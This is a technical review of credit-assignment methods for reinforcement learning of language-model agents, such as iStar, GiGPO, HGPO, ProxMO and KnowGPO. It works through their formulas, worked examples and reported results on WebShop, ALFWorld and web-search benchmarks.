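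4. The trainer converts the outcome rewards and the turn rewards into separate advantages and adds these together.

The score for the action $a_t$ compares the reward model with the previous version of the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, given the observations $o_{1:t}$ so far:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_{1:t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid o_{1:t})}$$

The loss for a pair of attempts is $-\log \sigma(r(\tau^+) - r(\tau^-))$, where $r(\tau)$ is the sum of an attempt's turn rewards, $\tau^+$ is the better attempt, $\tau^-$ is the worse one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the sums are 0.3 for the better attempt and 0.1 for the worse, the predicted probability that the better one is preferred is 55 percent, and training raises that probability. The method needs only a ranking, so it works with graded outcomes, whereas PRIME's loss requires a yes-or-no result.

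The final advantage of a turn is $A^E + \alpha A^S$, with $\alpha = 1$ in the experiments. $A^E$ is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole attempt. $A^S$ is the turn's reward, normalised by the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all turns in the eight attempts. If half the attempts succeed, every turn in a successful attempt has $A^E = +1$. If the reward of one of those turns is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, its final advantage is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat that turn even though the attempt succeeded.

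Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must buy an item that fits a description, and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle where the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The table shows success rates in percent for 7-billion-parameter models, with the average and spread over three runs. RLOO is an algorithm similar to GRPO. Its baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the other attempts.

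| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO, outcome only | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

The gain on VisualSokoban is clear. On WebShop, iStar leads GiGPO by 2.4 points, which is less than the spread of either method. In a single run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, iStar reached 80.5 percent on WebShop, compared with 74.2 for PRIME, 72.7 for GiGPO and 71.9 for RLOO. All these figures use the best validation result from each run, which favors methods whose performance fluctuates.

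The third test, SOTOPIA, consists of role-played conversations in which each speaker has a private goal. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well the speaker achieved it. These are the results on the harder scenarios:

| Model | Partner | GRPO | GRPO with iStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Itself | 7.92 ± 0.08 | 8.06 ± 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | 6.68 ± 0.03 | 7.16 ± 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Itself | 6.97 ± 0.24 | 7.11 ± 0.19 |
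| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | 6.42 ± 0.31 | 6.76 ± 0.18 |

The paper describes the first two rows as improvements of 14 and 48 percent. The actual gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points on the ten-point scale, or about 2 and 7 percent. Only the second gain is large compared with the spread between runs.

### Does the ablation isolate the noise?

The evidence against token rewards comes mainly from an ablation in which Liu and colleagues changed one part of iStar at a time and ran each version once.

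| Rewards | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| The game's own step rewards | not available | 87.5% |
| Turn rewards added to the outcome before computing advantages | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Token rewards | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| Turn rewards with separate advantages (iStar) | 89.1% | 93.0% |

Turn rewards beat token rewards by 7.1 points on WebShop. However, iStar's score of 89.1 percent with turn rewards is 2.6 points above its three-run average. That average is 5.0 points above PRIME's, but iStar and PRIME also differ in how they train the reward model. Turn rewards probably help, but it is unclear by how much.

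Training with token rewards still beat outcome-only training, by 5.4 points on WebShop and 3.2 on VisualSokoban, so the useful information they added outweighed any noise. Token rewards also beat VisualSokoban's own step rewards, which have no estimation error because they come from fixed rules (a point for each box on a target and a small penalty for each move). The amount of noise in a reward is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness.

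The third row of results also gives reason to doubt that granularity explains the large gain. That version used turn rewards, as iStar does, but merged them with the outcome reward before computing advantages, and it did slightly worse than token rewards on both tasks. Switching from token to turn rewards produced the large gain only when the advantages were also computed separately.

Liu and colleagues report no measurements of reward or gradient variance in the main text or appendix. They infer high variance from PRIME's validation curve on WebShop, which stalls and fluctuates. Other problems, such as a reward model that has become less accurate, could also cause this.

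The formulas suggest a more specific explanation than granularity, which is the number of token rewards that each method adds together. The log-probability of a turn is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so iStar's turn reward is a sum of token rewards, although a remark in the paper says that the token values are "summed and averaged". If it is a plain sum, iStar does not get the noise reduction that averaging would bring. But iStar does not add the rewards of later turns, whereas PRIME adds those of all remaining tokens. In a trajectory of ten turns with 100 tokens each, the first token's advantage then contains 100 token errors under iStar and 1,000 under PRIME. If each error has variance $s^2$ and any two errors have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the total error is 2,080 $s^2$ under iStar and 200,800 $s^2$ under PRIME. Normalising the rewards afterwards does not help,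 because it rescales signal and noise equally.

A fair test would keep the reward model the same and separately vary whether the trainer scores tokens or turns, and whether it adds up later rewards. It would also measure gradient variance.

### What happens with segments of different sizes?

Guo and colleagues come closest to such a test in single-answer mathematics. Their method, Segment Policy Optimization, uses no reward model. It cuts each answer into segments and samples nine continuations from each boundary to estimate the chance of success there. A segment's advantage is the change in this estimate from its start to its end. If five of nine continuations succeed from the start of a segment and two of nine succeed from its end, its advantage is 2/9 − 5/9 ≈ −0.33.

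These estimates are also noisy, for the same reasons as other Monte Carlo labels. At a success rate of one half, each estimate has a variance of 0.25/9, and the difference between two has a variance of 0.056, which is less than a quarter of the outcome's variance of 0.25. The errors don't build up, because each advantage involves only two estimates.

Guo and colleagues set segment boundaries by counting the tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9, because the answer could easily have gone another way at those points. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, segments with two such tokens gave slightly better accuracy than segments with five, and segments with 100 gave much lower accuracy. Finer credit evidently need not harm training when the estimates are unbiased and the trainer does not add them up. They conclude that token-level credit would improve results little further,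 but two uncertain tokens per segment was the finest division they tried. Finer segments also require more sampling.

The method's second component applies the advantage only to the uncertain tokens and leaves the others out of the update. The table shows how much each component contributed to accuracy on GSM8K.

| Credit | All tokens updated | Only uncertain tokens updated |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
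| Segments | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Leaving out the confident tokens improved GRPO by 7.9 points without using any step-level information. Adding segment credit improved it by only another 3.1 points, for the full method's total gain of 11.0.

A version for longer reasoning scored 73.6 percent on MATH500 when answers were limited to about 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0 percent for GRPO. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8 and 84.0 percent. Segment credit therefore seems to have taught the model mainly to reach the answer in fewer tokens.

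Step-level sampling does not always beat token rewards. Cui and colleagues compared PRIME, which uses token rewards, with VinePPO, which estimates the advantage of each reasoning step by sampling continuations. After 96 training steps on MATH, a 1.1-billion-parameter model had a validation accuracy of 18.8 percent with PRIME and 18.4 percent with VinePPO, too close to favour either method. Training took 1.2 hours with PRIME and 13.9 hours with VinePPO.

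### Turns and tokens together

For agents, the most direct comparison after iStar's is in *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). PPO has a second network that normally predicts the return at every token. Li and colleagues changed only the unit this network works on, so that it predicts once per turn and the whole response shares one advantage. They argue that token-level predictions drift towards an average because the states grow unevenly. Within a turn, each new state adds one token to the last, but between turns it adds a whole block of text from the environment, such as a web page. They report better results than with token-level PPO on WebShop and Sokoban, using the same amount of computation.

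This supports using turns, but for a different reason than Liu and colleagues give, since the noise comes from a badly trained baseline and not from token rewards. *SeeUPO* (2026) also treats the turn as the more natural unit for agents. All of these comparisons come from researchers proposing their own methods.

Trainers may not have to choose between the two. *VETTA* (2026) takes the overall level of credit for a response from a turn-level advantage and uses token-level advantages only to shift credit within the response. It first subtracts their mean, so that they cannot change the level:

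$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\mathrm{turn}} + \alpha\,\big(A_{k,j}^{\mathrm{tok}} - \bar A_k^{\mathrm{tok}}\big)$$

Here $k$ is the turn, $j$ is the token and $\bar A_k^{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the mean token advantage over the response. Suppose the turn has an advantage of +0.4, its three tokens have advantages of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The mean token advantage is +0.1, so the tokens' final advantages are +0.5, +0.3 and +0.4.

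In the error model above, subtracting the mean leaves each token with an error variance of $s^2(1-r)(1-1/L)$. The subtraction removes the part that all the errors share, which averaging cannot remove. With 100 tokens and a correlation of 0.2, the remaining variance is $0.79s^2$, and multiplying the centered rewards by $\alpha = 0.5$ reduces it to about $0.2s^2$. A smaller $\alpha$ would reduce it further but would also shrink the difference in reward between good and bad tokens.

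## What goes wrong when trajectories rarely pass through the same state?

Comparing the actions that trajectories took in the same state avoids biased step labels and uses no PRM that the policy could exploit, but it only works if states repeat.

### How GiGPO compares actions

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, the method of this kind that later papers most often build on. It works as follows:

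1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task, all from the same starting state.
2. Each attempt gets an advantage $A^E$ by comparison with the other attempts, as in GRPO.
3. The trainer looks for observations, such as web pages, that occur more than once in the eight attempts. These are the *anchor states*.
4. For every visit to an anchor state, it computes the discounted return, which is lower the longer the attempt still took to succeed.
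5. It compares the returns of all visits to that anchor state and adds the resulting step advantage $A^S$ to $A^E$.

For a visit at turn $t$, the formulas are

$$A_t = A^E + \omega A^S_t, \qquad A^S_t = \frac{R_t - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{F}, \qquad R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

The mean covers all visits to the same anchor state, and $F$ is either the standard deviation of their returns or 1. The experiments used a weight $\omega$ of 1 and a discount $\gamma$ of 0.95. Finding the groups takes only a table lookup, and this and the extra arithmetic together added about half a second to training iterations of 363 seconds.

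Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with an online shop. We can add numbers to their example by assuming a discount of 0.9, a final reward of 1, $F = 1$ and only two attempts, both starting from a page of search results. In attempt 1, the agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In attempt 2, it goes to the next page of results and never finds the right item.

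| Attempt and turn | Page | Action | Return | Step advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, turn 1 | Results | Open wrong item | 0.729 | +0.186 | +0.686 |
| 1, turn 2 | Wrong item | Go back | 0.81 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 1, turn 3 | Results | Open right item | 0.9 | +0.357 | +0.857 |
| 1, turn 4 | Right item | Buy | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 2, turn 1 | Results | Next page | 0 | −0.543 | −1.043 |

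The agents visited the results page three times, with a mean return of 0.543. Comparing the three actions taken there ranks them correctly, which GRPO could not do because it would give every turn of attempt 1 the same +0.5. But the wasted click still gets a positive step advantage, because the failed attempt lowers the mean. The wrong item's page occurs only once, so there is no other action to compare with going back, which gets less credit than the mistake it corrected.

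GiGPO clearly beat GRPO in the original experiments. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO, F = standard deviation | GiGPO, F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 86.1 ± 4.7 |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 90.2 ± 2.3 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 65.0 ± 3.2 | 67.4 ± 4.5 |
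| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1 ± 3.7 | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 75.2 ± 3.8 |

Fan and Liu (2026) replicated the gains in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, where they reran both algorithms with the smaller model. GiGPO was ahead by 9.7 points on ALFWorld and 10.8 on WebShop.

### When a state offers no useful comparison

If an anchor group has $n$ visits and $F = 1$, the step advantage equals

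$$R - \operatorname{mean}(R) = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\big(R - \operatorname{mean}(R_{\text{others}})\big)$$

where the last mean leaves out the visit in question. In a *singleton group*, $n$ is 1 and the step advantage is zero, however good or bad the action was. In a pair the factor is 1/2, and in a group of eight it is 7/8. Feng and colleagues use the same identity for whole attempts, where $n$ is always eight and the factor makes no difference. Anchor groups vary in size, so the same gap in returns earns a step less credit in a small group.

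Dividing by the standard deviation creates the opposite problem. In a pair with returns $a > b$, the mean is $(a+b)/2$, so the two visits differ from it by $\pm(a-b)/2$. The population standard deviation is also $(a-b)/2$, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. Returns of 0.9 and 0.81, where one attempt finished a turn sooner, produce the same update as returns of 0.9 and 0.

Training on pairs can also reward luck. Suppose two different actions are equally good and each leads to success half the time. In half of all such pairs, one attempt succeeds and the other fails, so the trainer gives one action +1 and the other −1 even though neither is better. Setting $F = 1$ at least avoids enlarging small gaps. Feng and colleagues considered that setting for a different reason: very easy and very hard tasks otherwise get outsized updates. It raised results on WebShop by 2.4 points at both model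 sizes, but the spread between runs was larger than that.

A large group doesn't help if all its returns are equal. When every visit to a state ends in failure, all the returns are 0 and so are all the step advantages. If the group also contains successes, the actions from failed attempts all get the same negative step advantage. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which the agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. In several failed attempts, the agent reached the closed cabinet. In one of them it then opened the cabinet, which was useful, and in others it went to a countertop. All these actions received a step advantage of −0.46.

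Making the returns differ does not fix this. When Zheng and colleagues gave failed attempts a final reward of −10 instead of 0, GiGPO's success rate on familiar ALFWorld tasks fell from 90.2 to 50.5 percent. With a discount of 0.95, the last action in a failed attempt then has a return of −10 and an action ten turns earlier has −6.0, so the returns differ only because of when the agent acted.

Exact matching also separates states that differ only in a trivial detail. In *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) mapped steps from early in training by text similarity and found many steps from failed attempts among those from successful ones. If two nearly identical steps, one from a failed attempt and one from a successful attempt, fall into separate singleton groups, they get opposite credit based entirely on what happened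 later in each attempt.

### Why plain text almost never repeats a state

In single-answer reasoning, the state is the whole text so far, so two answers share a state only until their first difference. Even if two answers had a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each next token, they would be identical after 50 tokens only 0.5 percent of the time.

The four short answers to the fraction problem at the start of this report overlap more than usual. Answers 1, 2 and 4 open with the same equation, so a trainer could compare their second lines. Their outcomes are 1, 0 and 1, which gives step advantages of +1/3, −2/3 and +1/3. These penalize the slip in answer 2 but also reward the sign error in answer 4. After the second line, each state appears in only one answer, so the third line of answer 4, which drops a minus sign, can't be compared with anything. Longer answers written in ordinary sentences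 would usually diverge within the first line.

GiGPO finds repeated states in agents' trajectories because it compares only the current observations, not the steps that led to them. ALFWorld builds its observations from templates, such as "You arrive at cabinet 1. The cabinet 1 is closed", so exact matches are common. Much of the repetition also comes from agents' mistakes, since agents that try ineffective actions or move in loops see the same page or room again.

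### How much do agents' trajectories overlap?

Published measurements of the share of singletons range from 3 to 79 percent, partly because some count groups and others count steps. Suppose three states occur once each and seven occur twelve times each. Singletons then make up 3 of 10 groups, or 30 percent, but only 3 of 87 steps, or 3.4 percent. The share of steps matters more for training because every step gets its own advantage.

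| Setting | Matching rule | Singletons as share of groups | Steps in singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GiGPO | Same observation | Under 35% | Not reported |
| ALFWorld, ProxMO paper | Same observation | 30–36%, if the figures count groups | 30–36%, if they count steps |
| ALFWorld, PGPO | Same observation | 22–40%, calculated from the next column's source | 3.2% |
| Web search, KnowGPO paper | Similarity of at least 0.9 | 79.4% | 48.2% |

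Feng and colleagues count groups. In *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (ProxMO), Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found 36.2 percent singletons at training iteration 40 and 30.2 percent at iteration 120. They describe these figures as shares of all steps, but the heading of their table calls them a distribution of group sizes.

Zheng and colleagues explicitly count actions. Only 3.2 percent of actions on ALFWorld were in singleton groups, and 81.4 percent were in groups of eight or more. Their breakdown by group size implies that singletons made up between 22 and 40 percent of the groups. The ProxMO figures fit that range well. If they were shares of steps, they would be about ten times higher than what Zheng and colleagues measured in the same environment, so they are most likely shares of groups too.

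Overlap is much rarer among agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. In *KnowGPO*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 16 attempts at each of 500 questions, for a total of 55,571 steps. They treated two steps as the same state if the retrieved texts had a similarity of at least 0.9. Of the resulting groups, 79.4 percent contained only one step, and they conclude that most of the intended comparisons cannot take place. However, 51.8 percent of the steps were in groups of two or more, and these groups included steps from 3.8 different attempts on average. The rule in GiGPO's paper groups only identical observations, so it would probably leave more steps without a match.

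Even these shares overstate how much a policy can learn from the comparisons. At iteration 10 of GiGPO's training on ALFWorld, more than a fifth of the groups had ten or more visits. Each task had only eight attempts, so some agents must have returned to the same state repeatedly. By iteration 140, most groups had six to eight members, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that all eight attempts were following the same successful route. If the agents also took the same action each time, the members of such a group differ only in their luck and speed afterwards.

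At least on ALFWorld, steps seem to lack a useful comparison more often because every visit to the same state earned the same return than because the state was visited only once. Zheng and colleagues found that only 36 percent of the steps in failed attempts came from a state that a successful attempt had also visited. For the other 64 percent, every visit to the state ended in failure, so the step advantage was zero apart from the effect of small penalties for invalid actions.

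Fan and Liu measured a step advantage of zero for 44.5 percent of ALFWorld steps and 33.7 percent of WebShop steps. They present this as a drawback of comparing only actions with the same history. But their formula also allows steps to be grouped by current observation alone, and on ALFWorld such groups rarely contain just one step. So most of the zeros there probably come from groups whose returns were all equal.

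### How serious is the loss?

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that identical states may be hard to find in complex environments, but point out that GiGPO then falls back to GRPO. If no state repeats, every $A^S$ is zero and only $A^E$ remains. GiGPO would lose its benefit over GRPO, but it would not collapse as policies trained on summed PRM scores did.

This argument covers only the case with no overlap. If a few states occur exactly twice and the trainer divides by the standard deviation, the steps taken from those states get an extra +1 or −1 that depends heavily on luck. GiGPO could then do slightly worse than GRPO.

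The results for search agents look like a partial fallback. Chen and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with both algorithms and report the following accuracy, averaged over three evaluation runs:

| Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH | 32.9% | 37.3% |
| GAIA | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Xbench-2505 | 46.0% | 44.0% |
| Xbench-2510 | 34.0% | 35.0% |

On web search, GiGPO leads by an average of 0.9 points, compared with about 13 on ALFWorld. A plausible reason for the smaller lead is that trajectories rarely pass through the same state, but web search also differs from ALFWorld in many other ways.

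Liu and colleagues go further and say that grouping identical states "fails in open-ended language environments where state overlap is rare", but they report no GiGPO run on SOTOPIA's open-ended conversations. Rare overlap also probably doesn't explain why GiGPO barely beat GRPO on VisualSokoban, because an agent on a small Sokoban board returns to an earlier state whenever it steps back and forth. Feng and colleagues report that GiGPO clearly outperformed GRPO on a 6 × 6 Sokoban puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model.

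The same criticism applies to Choudhury's PRM for ALFWorld, whose training labels also rely on repeated states. If a state occurs only once, its label is noisy because it comes from a single outcome. The PRM can still learn from similar states, but GiGPO gives such a state no step-level credit.

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applied GiGPO to dialogue, treating two turns as the same state only if the conversation visible to the agent had been identical up to that point. Once conversations diverged, turns without a match received only the advantage of the whole attempt. Feng and colleagues describe this fallback, which lets GiGPO run on open-ended dialogue. But with exact matching, few turns after the opening ones receive step-level credit. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) instead groups turns by a structured summary of the conversation.

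### The same observation after different histories

Matching on the current observation alone can also group steps that are not comparable. In the mug task, two agents may both read that they have arrived at a closed cabinet. One is carrying the heated mug and only has to open the cabinet and put it inside. The other has empty hands and should get the mug from the countertop, heat it and come back.

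With a discount of 0.9, the first agent's return for opening the cabinet is 0.9. The second agent still needs six more actions after walking to the countertop, so its return for that step is 0.9⁶, or 0.531. The mean of the two returns is 0.716, so the step advantages are +0.184 and −0.184. The second agent took the best action available, but its step advantage is negative because it was further from the goal.

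In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) call this problem context inconsistency. They compared the advantages from GRPO and GiGPO with those from groups in which both the observation and the recent history matched. Both algorithms' advantages differed from those of the matched groups, GRPO's by considerably more. The matched groups were scarce and small, so training only on them would waste most of the data and make the remaining estimates noisier.

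They argue that these deviations badly distort training, but the damage depends on how the trainer scales the returns. If it uses $F = 1$, the agent with empty hands gets −0.184 for walking to the countertop and −0.45 for an action that leads to failure, so training still favours the countertop. In general, subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the action taken, so mixing histories would mainly add noise. Repeated visits within one attempt break that condition, because an earlier action can affect a later return. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, the agent with empty hands in this pair gets −1 for either action, so the comparison no longer distinguishes a good action from a bad one.

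The remedy that He and colleagues propose, HGPO, compares each step at several depths of history. At depth 0 the group contains all visits with the same current observation, at depth 1 the previous observation must match too, and so on up to depth $K$. The final advantage is a weighted average in which deeper groups count for more:

$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k A_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{(k+1)^\alpha}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} (j+1)^\alpha}$$

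With $K = 2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Singletons weaken this method as well. If a step is grouped with other steps at depth 0 but is alone at depths 1 and 2, the two deeper groups contribute zero. Under the published formula, the step then keeps only a sixth of its depth-0 advantage.

In Fan and Liu's reruns, HGPO had a higher success rate than GiGPO on ALFWorld (87.8 percent to 85.5) but a lower one on WebShop (65.6 percent to 67.6). These differences are not much larger than the spread between evaluation seeds. Matching histories may help on some tasks, but the effect is small compared with the roughly 10 points that GiGPO gained over GRPO in the same reruns.

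HGPO also lacks GiGPO's protection against rare overlap, because its published objective leaves out $A^E$. The omission may make little difference on ALFWorld, where Zheng and colleagues report 89.7 percent success with the step advantage alone and 90.2 percent with $A^E$ added. However, Feng and colleagues saw a substantial drop on every task when they removed $A^E$. In an environment where no state repeats after the start, HGPO would give every later step an advantage of zero, and the policy would learn only from its first action.

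## Can the missing comparisons be recovered, and at what cost?

GiGPO has no step-level signal for a state that only one trajectory visits. Researchers have tried to recover one in four ways, each of which adds errors or overhead: matching similar states, describing states in terms that recur more often, making better use of the states that do repeat, and restarting several trajectories from the same point.

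### Matching similar states

The simplest change is to group observations with similar text. *STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), for example, matches structured observations exactly and groups free-text ones by similarity. But two pages with nearly identical text can require different actions.

Suppose an agent has to buy a black kettle for less than $30. Attempt 1 reaches the page of a $28 kettle and buys it. Attempt 2 reaches an almost identical page for a $38 kettle, goes back, opens a suitable kettle from another brand and buys that. Under exact matching, the $28 and $38 pages are singletons, so buying and going back both get a step advantage of zero. A similarity threshold would probably merge the two pages. With a discount of 0.9, the returns are 1 for buying and 0.81 for going back, which become +1 and −1 after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Training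 would then discourage the agent from leaving the overpriced kettle, even though leaving was the right decision and buying it would also have received −1.

In a real case from Chen and colleagues' search agents, two steps had retrieved texts with a similarity of 0.987 because both mentioned Chinese fir, forest research and a research laboratory. But one agent had found none of the 12 facts it needed, and the other had found eight.

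Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DiDPO*, express the trade-off as a formula. Their method is for coding agents. It cuts code edits into pieces and groups pieces from different attempts if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Up to constant factors, the expected squared error of a piece's advantage is at most

$$L^2\epsilon^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest mismatch within the group, $L$ is how strongly a mismatch can change a piece's contribution to the reward, $\sigma^2$ is the noise from the rest of the trajectory, and $m$ is the group size. If the constants are 1 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, an exactly matched pair has an error of 0.125. A looser group of eight with $L\epsilon = 0.2$ has a lower error of 0.07. A very loose group of 20 with $L\epsilon = 0.5$ has an error of 0.26, and adding members cannot bring it below 0.25.

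Wang and colleagues report outperforming comparable methods by more than 10 percent with a 7-billion-parameter coding model. However, each of their groups contains near-identical edits, whose advantages sum to zero. The advantages can therefore favour better versions of an edit over worse ones, but not that edit over a different one.

### ProxMO's continuous weights

A threshold gives full weight to a state just above it and none to a state just below. ProxMO, the method of Fang and colleagues, replaces groups with a weighted average over the other attempts at the task. It measures similarity by the words two observations share, with rare words counting for more. The weights and step advantages are

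$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}_{ik}/\tau)}, \qquad A^S_i = R_i - \sum_j w_{ij} R_j$$

where $R_i$ is the discounted return of attempt $i$ from the current turn. At the published setting of $\tau = 0.1$, a state with a similarity of 0.9 gets 37 percent of the weight of an identical state, and one with a similarity of 0.5 gets 0.7 percent.

The published formula leaves much of the singleton problem unsolved, because the sum includes the attempt's own state, which has a similarity of 1. If the states in the seven other attempts all have a similarity of 0.5, the attempt's own return gets 95 percent of the weight. The step advantage is then less than 5 percent of the gap between the attempt's return and the average of the others. The formula also compares only states at the same turn number, so it would not match two attempts that open the same page at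 turns 3 and 5. Fang and colleagues describe the method as weighting all states, so their code may compare more states than the formula does.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProxMO beat GiGPO by 5.4 points on ALFWorld and 4.8 on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it led by 5.0 and 1.7 points. These gains also include the effect of a second change, which gives slightly more credit for success on hard tasks and slightly less blame for failure on easy ones. At the published settings, this changes an advantage by at most 2.3 percent, so the step-level weighting probably accounts for most of the improvement. But most ALFWorld steps have an exact match, so these results are little evidence of how well ProxMO works where states rarely repeat.

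### Grouping searches by the facts found so far

Chen and colleagues designed KnowGPO for web search, where two agents can learn the same thing from different pages. It works as follows:

1. Before training, a language model breaks each question down into single facts that the answer depends on. It fills in the names using the known answer and one successful trajectory.
2. After each search, a second model checks which of these facts the evidence now supports. A confirmed fact stays confirmed.
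3. The trainer groups all searches that began with the same set of confirmed facts.
4. Each search earns one point per newly confirmed fact, and the trainer normalises these points within the group.
5. The final advantage is 0.7 times the trajectory's advantage plus 0.3 times the step advantage.

Suppose three agents have each confirmed facts 1 and 2. Their next searches confirm two, one and zero more facts, respectively, so their step advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

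In Chen and colleagues' sample, grouping steps by the set of facts put 97.8 percent of them in groups of two or more, compared with 51.8 percent when grouping by retrieved texts. Groups with a single step made up 19.0 percent of all groups. Part of the increase comes from unsuccessful searches, which leave the set of facts unchanged, so the agent's next search falls in the same group. The larger groups averaged 21 steps from only 4.7 different attempts.

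The table gives average accuracy over the four test sets from the previous section, calculated from the published results.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0% |
| GiGPO | 37.8% |
| Groups by known facts, with discounted returns as in GiGPO | 37.4% |
| Points for new facts, without these groups | 38.4% |
| Groups by known facts and points for new facts (KnowGPO) | 40.8% |

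Recovering the comparisons barely improved scores by itself. The new groups gave nearly every step something to be compared with, but training on them with GiGPO's returns scored about the same as GRPO. Scores improved only when Chen and colleagues also used a model judge to give a process reward for new facts. Differences between training runs may also explain part of that gain. With the step-level weight set to 0, KnowGPO's formula is the same as GRPO's, yet that run scored 6 points below the GRPO run on one test set and about 1 point above or below it on the others.

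KnowGPO's reward is harder to exploit than a sum of PRM scores because each fact counts only once. Its errors come mainly from the checking model, which agreed with human annotators on 94.7 percent of individual facts. If the model's errors were independent, it would get all 12 facts right only about half the time. A wrongly confirmed fact also stays in the state until the attempt ends. An agent that reaches the answer by a route not on the list earns no points for that route.

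### Letting the agent write its own state

Tool-using agents that talk to customers rarely see the same conversation twice. *Not Every User Says It All* therefore has the agent write a short structured note, hidden from the customer, before each action. The note lists what the task requires, what information is missing, and what the last three tool calls returned. The trainer reduces the note to a key with four parts: the type of booking, the pending action, which details are known, and the type of result from the last tool call. The key omits the values of the details, so an agent booking for Friday can share a state with one booking for Sunday.

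The paper illustrates this with three attempts to book a restaurant. All three agents know the area, the type of food and the number of people, but not the day. Two ask for the day and later succeed, while the third books without it and fails. Their mean discounted return is 0.544, and the spread of rewards over all eight attempts is 0.5, so the failed agent's step advantage is (0 − 0.544)/0.5 = −1.09. Dividing by the spread for the whole task avoids the automatic +1 and −1 that GiGPO gives to pairs.

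The notes do not have to be accurate. If all the agents wrongly record the day as missing after the customer has given it, they still share a key, so the trainer still compares similar situations. Inconsistent mistakes do more harm because they can separate identical situations or merge different ones.

In the main tests, each of the simulated customer's sentences had a 40 percent chance of being lost. On the booking tasks of ToolWOZ, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with the new method succeeded 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for GRPO, and a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 81.5 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent. The main tables do not include GiGPO. The new method began from a model fine-tuned on 33 of its own dialogues, while the GRPO runs began from the original model. When GRPO began from the same fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model and wrote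 the same notes, it reached only 60.1 percent, so the grouping explains the gain, not the note-taking.

Even so, more than half the turns had no usable group. The trainer kept a group only if it included turns from at least three of the eight attempts, and the share of turns in such groups rose from 30 percent early in training to 48 percent at the end. Without the fine-tuned start, that share fell from 24 to 19 percent. The researchers also had to design the key by hand for each kind of task, which would be difficult for open-ended work.

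### Which comparisons deserve trust?

Credit can be misleading even at a state that every attempt visits. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a state where seven of eight attempts took action A, and six of these succeeded. The eighth took action B and also succeeded. Ignoring discounts, GiGPO gives each success +0.38 and the failure −2.65. Action B therefore gets +0.38 while A averages −0.05, although B's score comes from a single success.

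Their method, evidence-calibrated policy optimization (ECPO), gives step-level credit at a state only if

- it occurs at least seven turns into the attempt,
- the attempts visited it at least twice,
- they took at least two distinct actions there, and
- their returns differ.

Otherwise every step keeps only its trajectory's advantage. The condition on distinct actions removes groups in which every agent did the same thing.

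For the remaining states, ECPO averages the returns of each action and moves the averages of rarely tried actions towards the overall mean:

$$\tilde\mu_a = \frac{n_a \bar G_a + \kappa \mu}{n_a + \kappa}$$

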